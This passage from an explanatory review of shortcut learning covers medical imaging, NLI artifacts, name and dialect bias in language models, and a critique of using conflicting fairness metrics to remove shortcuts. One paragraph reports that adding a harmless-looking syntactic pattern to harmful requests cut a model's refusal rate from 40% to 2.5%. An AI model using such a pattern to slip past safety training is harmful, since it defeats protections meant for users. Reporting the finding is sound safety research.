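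To correct this, they first trained the whole network on pneumonia, using data without the skew, and then retrained only its last layer on the skewed heart failure data. This raised the score to 0.84. With so few patients, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92) overlap slightly. The method also needs a related task with unskewed data, but it doesn't require knowing which trait is the shortcut.

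Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, chose labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They trained a standard image network to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The Medical Independent (2025) reported an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from a US research project on osteoarthritis and concluded that the predictions reflected neither chance nor a hidden truth about knees.

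One likely shortcut is to identify the equipment, which differs between clinics whose patients may also eat differently. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. An X-ray can carry information about a patient's age or sex, and both are related to drinking, so *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) goes too far in arguing that these tasks should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. Still, the experiment shows that a score above chance on held-out images is weak evidence of a medical finding.

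### Newer medical models

Researchers have since found shortcuts in tasks other than diagnosis, such as segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or a lesion. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) studied fetal ultrasound images that still contained the calipers and text added by the clinician. Heatmaps indicated that the network used these marks to place the outline.

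Photographers usually place skin lesions in the middle of the frame. Many image networks add a border of zeros around the picture before processing it, and this border lets the network work out how far a pixel is from the edge. A network trained on centred lesions can therefore learn to rely on this central position and miss lesions near the edge. Cropping the training images at random positions reduces the problem.

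One of the paper's reviewers called both shortcuts self-evident and their remedies obvious. Lin and colleagues replied that fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used random cropping, and that published models visibly fail on lesions near the border. If so, many of the models in those papers may score lower on photographs that patients take themselves than the papers report.

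Some predictive patterns are too faint for a person to see. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether adversarially fragile features help networks classify medical images. They altered each training image very slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image with that class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged and the labels would look wrong, since only the fragile patterns matched them. A second network trained on these data still scored 59.2% on the original tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

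For comparison, they trained networks with an extra loss term that penalised any change in the output after a tiny change to the image. This discourages a network from using fragile features. They tested all the networks on the original test images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, in per cent.

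| Dataset | Training | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6 | 24.9 |
| Tissue slides | With penalty | 76.1 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9 | 27.7 |
| Retinal scans | With penalty | 72.6 | 60.9 |

The fragile features raised accuracy on the original images and lowered it on the corrupted ones, so they were shortcuts. The exception was pneumonia, where the penalty did not improve accuracy on corrupted X-rays. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the corruptions were artificial, so Mouton and colleagues recommend further testing on data from independent sources.

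Shortcuts of this kind are hard to detect from scores or heatmaps. *Mask of Truth* (2025) measured how well networks performed on medical images with parts covered. It found strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. It found no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, an eye disease, but warns that a model can use the wrong feature within the correct region.

*RoentMod* (2026) used a generative model to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays. Existing classifiers often raised their estimates for other diseases as well. Some of this may be reasonable, since chest diseases occur together and can look alike, but a classifier that works this way could report a disease the patient doesn't have.

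Pretraining on large collections has not removed the hospital shortcut. Foundation models for pathology learn from large numbers of unlabelled tissue slides, and developers then build classifiers on the features these models extract. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models. For each image, they found the images with the most similar features, then divided the number that showed the same type of tissue but came from another hospital by the number that showed a different type but came from the same hospital. A ratio above 1 means that biology shapes the features more than the hospital does. Only one of the ten models exceeded 1, and only slightly.

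The classifiers' errors suggest that they used the hospital information encoded by the model, which they could have ignored. They tended to confuse an image with images of other cancer types from the same hospital. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all the models, though to very different degrees. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a shortcut in a foundation model's features can spread to every classifier that uses it.

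Models that accept both images and text can also take the shortcut of answering from the question alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical benchmarks. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 81% to 68%. The written case history may be enough to answer some of these questions, so the 68% may not all come from shortcuts. Even so, a high score on the benchmark is a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

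*MIRAGE* (2026) trained a model that was never given any images, and the model took first place on a standard benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. The paper also found that leading models described missing images in detail, including signs of disease, and that their scores fell markedly when they were told to guess without the image.

### Clues in the wording

Researchers in language processing had used the same check years earlier. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build the widely used SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

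In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, but the classifier was right 67% of the time without seeing the premise, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets and beat the same kind of baseline on several of them.

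The clues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so words such as "nobody" and "never" signalled a contradiction. When workers wrote a hypothesis that follows from the caption, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog". When they wrote one that might or might not be true, they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention. These additions made the hypothesis longer, so its length was also a clue, as it is for some reward models that score chatbots' answers.

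A hypothesis-only baseline can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. One of the best systems of the time scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. The second set may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap of about 21 points is probably an upper estimate of what the shortcut contributed.

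McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced a more direct test, called HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models judge a hypothesis to be true whenever all its words appear in the premise. That rule works for the premise "The judge and the lawyer slept" and the hypothesis "The lawyer slept", but it fails for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which contain the same words. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. The test also covers two narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it.

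The models were trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a language model that had already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. It scored 84% on MultiNLI's test data. On HANS, it was almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. For each version of the rule, though, its accuracy was below 20% on the pairs where that version failed, compared with 50% for guessing.

Among roughly 393,000 training examples, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that fitted the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to steer the models away from the rule. When they added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the models did far better, so the earlier poor scores were not due to an inability to represent word order.

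Internal test scores did not show which models had learned the rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the last layer's random starting values and the order of the examples. On MultiNLI, the internal test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

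### Names and sentiment

A classifier that judges the emotion in a text can also rely on words with no emotional content. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites sentiment models that used the distribution of stop words, such as "the" and "of". People's names can also act as shortcuts.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems that research teams had entered in a competition. The systems had learned to rate the strength of emotions in tweets from 0 to 1. The researchers created 8,640 sentences by filling templates such as "[name] feels angry" with names common among African Americans or European Americans, and with male or female names and nouns. They then compared ratings for pairs of sentences that differed only in the person. A system that based its ratings only on the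 emotion would rate both sentences the same.

More than three-quarters of the systems tended to give higher ratings to one gender or one race. Most gave higher ratings for anger, fear and sadness with African American names, and for joy with European American names. The average differences were small, below 0.03, but in some systems they reached 0.34. A shift of 0.03 would hardly change an accuracy score on ordinary tweets, but it could matter to a company that sorts complaints by how angry they seem.

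This audit measures whether a name affects the output, but not where the effect comes from. Many of the systems used word representations learned from other text, so the association may have been absent from the labelled tweets. In that case, removing gendered words from the tweets would not have removed it.

### Do larger models still take shortcuts?

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that the word-overlap failure shrank in larger language models with more pretraining, which did better on HANS after learning from the same MultiNLI data. The improvement depended on the few exceptions to the word-overlap pattern in that data. When the researchers removed exceptions from the training set, the pretrained models did as badly as models without pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to help a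 model learn more from each exception, but the model still needs exceptions to learn from.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on three artificial reasoning tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. In training, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% the true one. Averaged over the three tasks, the model trained the standard way had 68.8% accuracy and scored 19.4% for robustness when the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised the robustness score only to 23.3%, while filtering the training data raised it to 54.6%.

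Standard training was unlikely to avoid the shortcut in this experiment, because using it lowered the loss, as in Coloured MNIST. The model also had only 3.2 million parameters, while a modest language model has about two thousand times as many. Cao and colleagues present their method as a remedy for large language models, but these results can't show how often such models take shortcuts.

Large language models can also ignore the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested models from the LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM families. These models tended to classify a hypothesis as implied by the premise when the hypothesis had probably appeared in their training data, whatever the premise was. This shortcut relies on what a model learned in training rather than on crowd workers' word choices. It is harder to remove because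 models should use what they learned in training for most other tasks.

Names still affect language models' advice as well. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for example on how much to offer for a used bicycle. The advice was less favourable for names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favourable for those associated with Black women. The difference largely disappeared when the question included a relevant number, such as an estimate of the item's value, so the models relied on the name most when they had little other relevant information.

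*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' responses to the same statements in African American English and standard American English. Larger models expressed less prejudice than smaller ones when a prompt mentioned race openly, but more when only the dialect indicated it. Neither study uses a labelled task, so they don't measure a loss of accuracy. They indicate that making a model larger can reduce the form of a bias that people test for without reducing its other forms.

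Larger models can also be more prone to shortcuts in their prompts. Users often put a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a cue to these examples, such as a word that always accompanied one label, and then put the cue into test questions whose correct label was different. Accuracy fell, and larger models were more likely to follow the cue. A plausible reason is that larger models are better at finding patterns in a prompt, including unintended ones.

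*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect of size on a set of tests that included word overlap, both with and without examples in the prompt. This seems at odds with the improvement on HANS, but the models there had been trained on thousands of labelled inference examples, while the models in this study were given the task only through their prompts. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering notably reduced its reliance on shortcuts.

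Grammar can also be a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied sentence patterns, or sequences of word types such as adverb, verb and noun. If geography questions in training tend to share one pattern, a model can learn to associate that pattern with geography. It may then answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because the question has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?".

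To test this, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models on artificial data in which each pattern went with one subject. Models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters did worse on questions that paired a subject with an unfamiliar pattern. By rewording questions from a public training collection, they also found signs of the shortcut in finished models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

The same weakness affects safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers added text with a pattern typical of harmless tasks to 1,000 harmful requests, the refusal rate of one OLMo-2 model fell from 40% to 2.5%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and many of them reason at length before they answer. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this reasoning should help, but they tested it on inference questions, not on grammatical patterns or refusals.

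## Why might conflicting metrics remove shortcuts?

Larger models and longer training have not reliably removed shortcuts, so it is natural to try changing the training objective. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, propose judging a model by several conflicting metrics. Their position paper is about "responsible AI", the effort to make systems fair, private and robust as well as accurate. Many of the field's metrics conflict mathematically, and the usual response is to pick one and drop the rest.

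Dai and Xiao argue for keeping all the conflicting metrics, because they represent the values of different people and together capture more of a concept such as fairness than any single definition can. They also claim that optimising conflicting metrics together works as implicit regularisation, a restraint on training that helps a model do well on new data. In the May 2025 version of their paper, they applied this argument to shortcuts, claiming that performing well on inconsistent metrics at the same time *forces* a model to abandon shortcuts.

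The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Embracing Contradiction* keeps the argument about regularisation in its abstract. In their conference slides, Dai and Xiao state the point about shortcuts more cautiously, saying that performing well on inconsistent metrics "helps" models avoid them.

### Metrics that no model can satisfy together

Dai and Xiao distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. Intra-concept inconsistency arises when several metrics formalise the same concept, such as fairness, and no model can fully satisfy them all. Inter-concept trade-offs arise between different concepts, as when a stronger privacy guarantee lowers accuracy.

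The standard case of intra-concept inconsistency is the impossibility theorem of fairness, which Alexandra Chouldechova published in one form in 2017. Suppose a classifier flags some patients as sick, and a share p of the patients in a group really are. Let TPR be the share of sick patients it flags, FPR the share of healthy patients it flags, and PPV the share of flagged patients who are sick. A group of N patients then produces pN·TPR correct alarms and (1 − p)N·FPR false ones. The ratio of false to correct alarms is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

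FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR.

It is reasonable to want a classifier to have the same PPV, TPR and FPR for two groups, but if the groups have different values of p, it can't equalise all three unless it produces no false positives. In the hospital study described earlier, the pneumonia rates were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A classifier with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 at both hospitals would have to flag 10.4% of the healthy patients at Mount Sinai and 0.24% of those at the NIH.

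Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in 2016. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of disease, so that 30% of the patients who receive a score of 0.3 are sick. Unless two groups have equal rates of disease or prediction is perfect, a score can't be calibrated in each group and also have the same average for sick patients in both groups and the same average for healthy patients in both groups.

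The conflict can be mild in practice. With disease rates of 30% and 34%, the same formula gives false positive rates of 8.6% and 10.3%, so a regulator who tolerated a gap of two percentage points could accept the classifier on all three metrics. Andrew Bell and colleagues argued this in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), and Dai and Xiao rely on their argument when they recommend tolerance ranges instead of exact equality.

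This mathematics does not involve features, so two classifiers with the same error rates in each group satisfy the formula equally well, even if one relies on the lungs and the other on the metal token in the corner. The theorem establishes that metrics conflict, but linking that conflict to shortcuts requires a separate argument. Dai and Xiao offer three mechanisms for this link.

### Gradient conflict

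Two objectives are in gradient conflict when their gradients, g₁ and g₂, have a negative inner product. A small gradient step of size η on the first loss then raises the second by about −η g₁·g₂. Training on the sum of both losses settles where the two gradients cancel, so the model can lower either loss only by raising the other. Dai and Xiao argue that this prevents a model from overfitting to one metric.

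Whether a conflict between objectives restrains a shortcut depends on what they disagree about. Take a model with one weight on the core feature and one on the shortcut. Suppose the first loss falls equally fast when either weight grows, so its gradient is g₁ = (−1, −1). Suppose the second rises with the core weight and falls with the shortcut weight, so its gradient is g₂ = (3, −1). The inner product is −3 + 1 = −2, so the objectives conflict. The summed gradient is (2, −2). Training moves against the gradient, so despite the conflict, the next step shrinks the core weight and enlarges the shortcut weight.

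Swapping the roles of the two weights in g₂ leaves the inner product the same but reverses the outcome. We therefore can't tell from a negative inner product whether a second objective works against a shortcut. Researchers who train one network on several tasks often see such conflict as a nuisance, and some use "gradient surgery" to remove the conflicting part of each update.

### Choosing among models that tie

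The second mechanism depends on many different models doing about equally well on a single metric. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best, so that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε, where f* is the best model available. If some models in the set use the shortcut and others don't, we can use a second metric to choose among them while keeping the loss within ε of the best.

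D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that score about the same on an internal test. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

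They illustrate the idea with the standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.2 a day. But at the epidemic's peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once with the first pair, and about 30% with the second. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but separately measuring how long patients stay infectious can show which is right.

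D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training each network many times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the copies on tests that ordinary evaluation leaves out. Fifty copies of a standard image network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also varied less on the standard test than on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of these copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera.

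The most direct evidence about shortcuts comes from the language model BERT. Researchers pretrained five copies on the same text, then trained each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' judgements and people's was always between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure reliance on gender, they checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They correlated the differences in ratings with the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models trained in the same way. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

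Accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender in both tasks, so a developer who measured accuracy and reliance could choose a model that relied much less on gender and give up almost no accuracy. But even the best of the hundred models had a correlation of about 0.3 on the first task, so choosing among them would weaken the shortcut without removing it.

The method can't find a model that training never produces. Shah and colleagues' networks all ignored the complex features, so using a second metric to choose among them would not have found a better one. Dai and Xiao cite a result that the Rashomon set grows exponentially in size with √ε, and infer that a company looking for a fairer model should allow the largest error its business can accept. A bigger set gives more choice, but the result covers only the number of models, not which features they use or whether ordinary training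 would produce them.

The second metric also has to test for the particular shortcut. Among the fifty image networks, D'Amour and colleagues found little correlation between performance on one kind of damaged image and performance on another, so choosing the network that performs best on pixelated images would not reliably give one that performs well on low-contrast images. A small test set can also make the choice depend on chance. Ten copies of a skin disease classifier differed in accuracy on patients with one lighter skin type, but random differences between test images could largely explain the variation. Chance was a less convincing explanation for the variation on one darker skin type.

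Choosing among models with equal internal scores cannot remove a shortcut when the best score requires it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure and give the surgical ink around moles as an example. A surgeon who marks a mole may know something that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink can add information that no other feature supplies. Coloured MNIST has the same problem. In such cases, a developer can remove the shortcut only by accepting a lower internal score.

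Dai and Xiao also discuss the Pareto front, the set of models that can't improve on one metric without getting worse on another. They suggest that developers can use it to swap one model for another without sacrificing accuracy for fairness. But this is possible only when the current model is not yet on the front, because a model on the front can't become fairer without getting worse on another metric. For example, a BERT model that relies heavily on gender is not on the front if an equally accurate one relies on it less.

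### The two examples

According to the third mechanism, a model that takes a shortcut to do well on one metric will do badly on another, and the errors will reveal the shortcut. Dai and Xiao call this "cross-metric debugging". In the May 2025 version they support it with one example from medical imaging and one from text classification, but the study they cite for each tested something else.

The medical example is about differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data only slightly changes the probability distribution over trained models. Dai and Xiao claim that a "differential-privacy loss" limits memorisation, raising the AUC by 5% at an external hospital but lowering it by 2% on the internal test. They cite Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021), *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, which introduces software for private training and tries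 it on two tasks.

In one task, networks classified chest X-rays of children as showing pneumonia or not. Ziller and colleagues tested them on 624 images from the same dataset as the training images. They did not test on images from an external hospital, so the study has no counterpart to the 5% gain. The internal loss was also much larger than 2%.

| Training | Privacy budget (ε) | Mean AUC | Range over ten runs |
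|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | none | 0.960 | 0.946–0.971 |
| Private | 0.52 | 0.848 | 0.814–0.881 |
| Private, looser guarantee | 2.69 | 0.882 | 0.868–0.899 |

A smaller ε means stronger privacy (this ε is unrelated to the tolerance of the Rashomon set). Privacy may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers used a different optimiser for private training. In the other task, outlining the liver in CT scans, private training made little difference. The overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.943 with private training and 0.950 without it. This test also used scans from the same collection as the training data.

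Describing privacy as a loss is also inaccurate for this study. Ziller and colleagues used an algorithm that computes a gradient for each training image, shortens any gradient above a set length and adds random noise to the combined update. The model still minimises the ordinary loss, but with noisier and more limited information about each patient. The procedure does not distinguish a hospital's mark from a sign of pneumonia.

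The study comes closest to addressing shortcuts in its discussion, where Ziller and colleagues mention earlier work in which differential privacy made models less susceptible to backdoor attacks. They attribute this to the regularising effect of the noise. A backdoor trigger is a planted shortcut, so it is worth testing whether differential privacy also affects ordinary shortcuts. The effect could go either way. A model that can't memorise the exceptions to a shortcut might have to learn the core feature to get them right, or it might just get them wrong.

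For the text example, Dai and Xiao claim that optimising a classifier for both sentiment accuracy and independence from gender removes its reliance on names and improves its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, on text from other domains. They cite Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, an influential fairness paper that has no experiments on text, names or sentiment.

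Hardt and colleagues studied race and lending using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a record of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. For a lender that profits when at least 82% of its borrowers repay, they calculated the most profitable cut-off scores under several definitions of fairness, including *demographic parity* and *equalised odds*. Demographic parity requires every group to get loans at the same rate. Equalised odds requires that the decision not depend on race among people who will repay, or among people who won't. Ignoring race and using a single cut-off earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

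The method takes a finished score and applies different cut-offs to different groups, sometimes with a random element, without training a model. A score that relied on a shortcut would rely on it just as much afterwards. The method also uses each applicant's race to make the decision, so a system can meet equalised odds while taking race as a direct input.

These two studies provide no evidence for the third mechanism, so until experiments support it, the case for it rests on reasoning alone. The mechanism could still be real: independence from gender might reduce a classifier's reliance on names, and privacy might help a model at a new hospital.

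### A lesion and a hospital tag

A small constructed example can test that reasoning. Half of the patients are sick. Each image may show a lesion, a hospital tag, both, or neither. The presence of a lesion agrees with the label 85% of the time at every hospital. The presence of a tag agrees with the label 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time elsewhere. Among patients with the same label, the tag and the lesion are independent.

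A model could use a simple rule, such as following the tag, following the lesion, or calling everyone healthy. Following the tag is the most accurate of these in training. Combining the tag and the lesion could not improve on it, because the tag is right about 77% of the time when the two disagree. The failure in this example is therefore structural, and standard training would favour the shortcut.

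Now add a second metric that measures how far a rule's answers depend on the tag, and score each rule by

accuracy − λ × dependence,

where the weight λ sets how much the second metric counts. For equalised odds, take the sick patients and subtract the share called sick among those without the tag from the share among those with it. Do the same for the healthy patients, and average the sizes of the two differences. For demographic parity, compare all patients with the tag to all patients without it, whatever their label.

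| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap under equalised odds | Gap under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tag | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the lesion | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Always say healthy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The lesion rule has no gap under equalised odds, because the tag and the lesion are independent once the label is known. But 95% of tagged patients are sick, compared with 5% of untagged patients, so lesions are more common among tagged patients. The rule calls 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% of tagged patients sick and 18.5% of untagged patients, which gives the difference of 0.63 in the table.

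Under equalised odds, the tag rule scores 0.95 − λ, while the lesion rule scores 0.85 whatever the weight λ. The lesion rule scores highest whenever λ is above 0.10, however large λ is, even if rules can combine the two features. A developer who knew that the tag was the problem could set λ to 1.

With demographic parity as the second metric, the lesion rule's score drops to 0.85 − 0.63λ. It beats the tag rule only when λ is above about 0.27 (where 0.37λ exceeds 0.10), and it beats calling everyone healthy, which scores 0.50, only when λ is below about 0.56. The tag rule therefore wins at a weight of 0.2 and the lesion rule wins at 0.4. At 0.7, the best of the three rules is to call everyone healthy, which removes the shortcut but also ignores the image and diagnoses no one.

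The range of usable weights is even narrower if a rule can combine the features. Above a weight of about 0.49, a rule can beat the lesion rule by following the lesion in untagged patients but ignoring a random 77% of the lesions in tagged patients. This rule uses the tag to satisfy demographic parity: it labels 18.5% of each group sick, so its gap is zero. Its training accuracy is 54%.

The method stops working when the tag predicts the label perfectly. If the tag agrees with the label in a fraction t of the training examples, the lesion rule beats the healthy rule under demographic parity only when λ is below 1/(2(2t − 1)). As t rises towards 1, this upper limit falls to 0.5 and the lower limit rises to 0.5, so the range of λ that works disappears. Equalised odds also fails at t = 1, but because measuring the gap requires sick patients without the tag and healthy patients with it, and there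 aren't any. The first COVID-19 datasets had the same flaw, so neither metric could have separated the disease from the source of the images.

### What the second metric has to do

The example gives a condition for any second metric. Write A for a rule's accuracy in training and G for its penalty under the second metric. The core rule beats the shortcut rule when

λ(G_shortcut − G_core) > A_shortcut − A_core,

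and it must also stay ahead of rules that use neither feature. The second metric must cost the shortcut more than it costs the core feature, by enough to outweigh the shortcut's advantage in accuracy.

Conflict between the metrics is not enough to remove a shortcut. Suppose the second metric is the number of patients sent for a follow-up scan, which a hospital may want to keep low. This conflicts with accuracy, because half of the patients are sick and a fully accurate rule would send all of them for a scan. But the tag rule and the lesion rule both send half of the patients for a scan, so the penalty lowers their scores by the same amount, and the tag rule scores higher than the lesion rule at every λ. The tag rule remains the best choice until λ reaches 0.9, when calling every patient healthy becomes the best choice.

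A second metric can also remove a shortcut without conflicting with the first. If the lesion agreed with the label 95% of the time, like the tag, the two rules would tie on accuracy. Any positive weight on equalised odds would then select the lesion rule, which would have no gap and the highest possible accuracy on these features. This is the underspecified case, and D'Amour and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that training methods that favour the right features need not reduce internal accuracy.

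In the original example, the metrics conflict only because the features are imperfect. Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier that is always correct satisfies equalised odds. Demographic parity penalises even a perfect classifier, which in the lesion-and-tag data would call 95% of the tagged patients sick and 5% of the others, a gap of 0.90. Demographic parity therefore conflicts more deeply with accuracy than equalised odds does, but it works less well against the shortcut.

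### When removing dependence adds a shortcut

The example assumes that the lesion has no relation to the tag once the label is known. Hardt and colleagues show what can happen without this assumption by constructing two situations, each with a group variable A that is −1 or +1, an outcome Y and a score.

In one example, a feature X₂ reflects the outcome and is related to the group, A, only through the outcome. An applicant's record of past payments might be such a feature. Another feature, X₁, only marks the group. The most accurate score is X₂ + A, but the best score that satisfies equalised odds is X₂ alone, so enforcing equalised odds removes the group from the decision. The example has the same structure as the lesion and the tag.

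In the other, a single feature X₃, such as income, determines the chance of repayment. Income differs between the groups, but the group makes no difference once income is known. The most accurate score is X₃, which doesn't use the group but still violates equalised odds. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is X₃ − A. Adding the second metric therefore makes the score depend on the group, and two people with the same income get scores that differ by 2 if they belong to different groups.

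Hardt and colleagues prove that the outcome, the group, the most accurate score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both situations. No test that uses only these quantities can show whether equalised odds has removed a dependence on the group or created one, so finding out requires knowing what the features mean.

A hospital could resemble the second situation if its patients tended to arrive later in the disease, with larger lesions. Lesions would then be easier to see in its images even among patients with the same label, so the lesion rule would have a gap under equalised odds. A small gap need not matter much. If the gap were 0.2 and the rule's accuracy stayed at 0.85, the lesion rule would still be the best of the three for any weight between 0.125 and 1.75. A large gap would bring back the problem with demographic parity, where too strong a penalty also removes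 the core feature.

### Diversity or inconsistency?

Dai and Xiao consider the objection that the benefits they describe come from the diversity of the metrics, not from inconsistency between them. They concede that diverse metrics could in principle be consistent, and that consistent metrics would be preferable if they represented people's values equally well. But they reply that real values conflict, so any set of metrics broad enough to represent them will almost inevitably be inconsistent. Insisting on consistency would mean discarding metrics and losing some of the diversity.

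This argument is a reasonable defence of keeping many fairness metrics, but it doesn't support the claim about shortcuts, because it treats inconsistency as a side effect of diversity and not as the cause of the benefit. In the lesion-and-tag example, equalised odds works because it measures whether the answers change with the tag among patients with the same label, which accuracy doesn't measure. Counting follow-up scans also makes the metrics more diverse, but it does nothing about the tag. Diversity helps only if at least one metric distinguishes the shortcut from the core feature.

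Dai and Xiao also argue from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. They suggest that a model trained and judged on several inconsistent metrics is less likely to exploit the flaws of any one of them. This is plausible when the metrics have different flaws. But a hospital that scored the tag rule on its own images would get high accuracy, AUC and F₁, since the tag is right for 95% of those patients. A single measurement at a hospital where the tag has no predictive value would expose the rule without conflicting with accuracy.

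## Does requiring good results in every group or hospital remove shortcuts?

A second metric discourages a shortcut when relying on the shortcut lowers that metric more than relying on the core feature does. Worst-group accuracy is such a metric if the groups separate the examples where the shortcut is right from those where it is wrong. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, call these groups the *shortcut group* and the *leftover group*. Relying more on the shortcut raises accuracy in the shortcut group and lowers it in the leftover group, whereas relying more on the core feature should not lower accuracy in either.

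In the lesion-and-tag example, the label and the tag together define four groups. The tag rule is right for every sick patient with a tag and every healthy patient without one, but wrong for everyone else, so its worst-group accuracy is 0. Calling everyone healthy also scores 0. The lesion rule scores 0.85 in all four groups, and no combination of the two features can beat that in its worst group, because only the lesion helps separate sick from healthy patients when they all have a tag or all lack one. Requiring good results in every group also means the developer doesn't have to find a suitable weight λ. Like equalised odds, this requirement fails to remove the shortcut if the training data contain no exceptions to the tag rule.

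### Group distributionally robust optimisation

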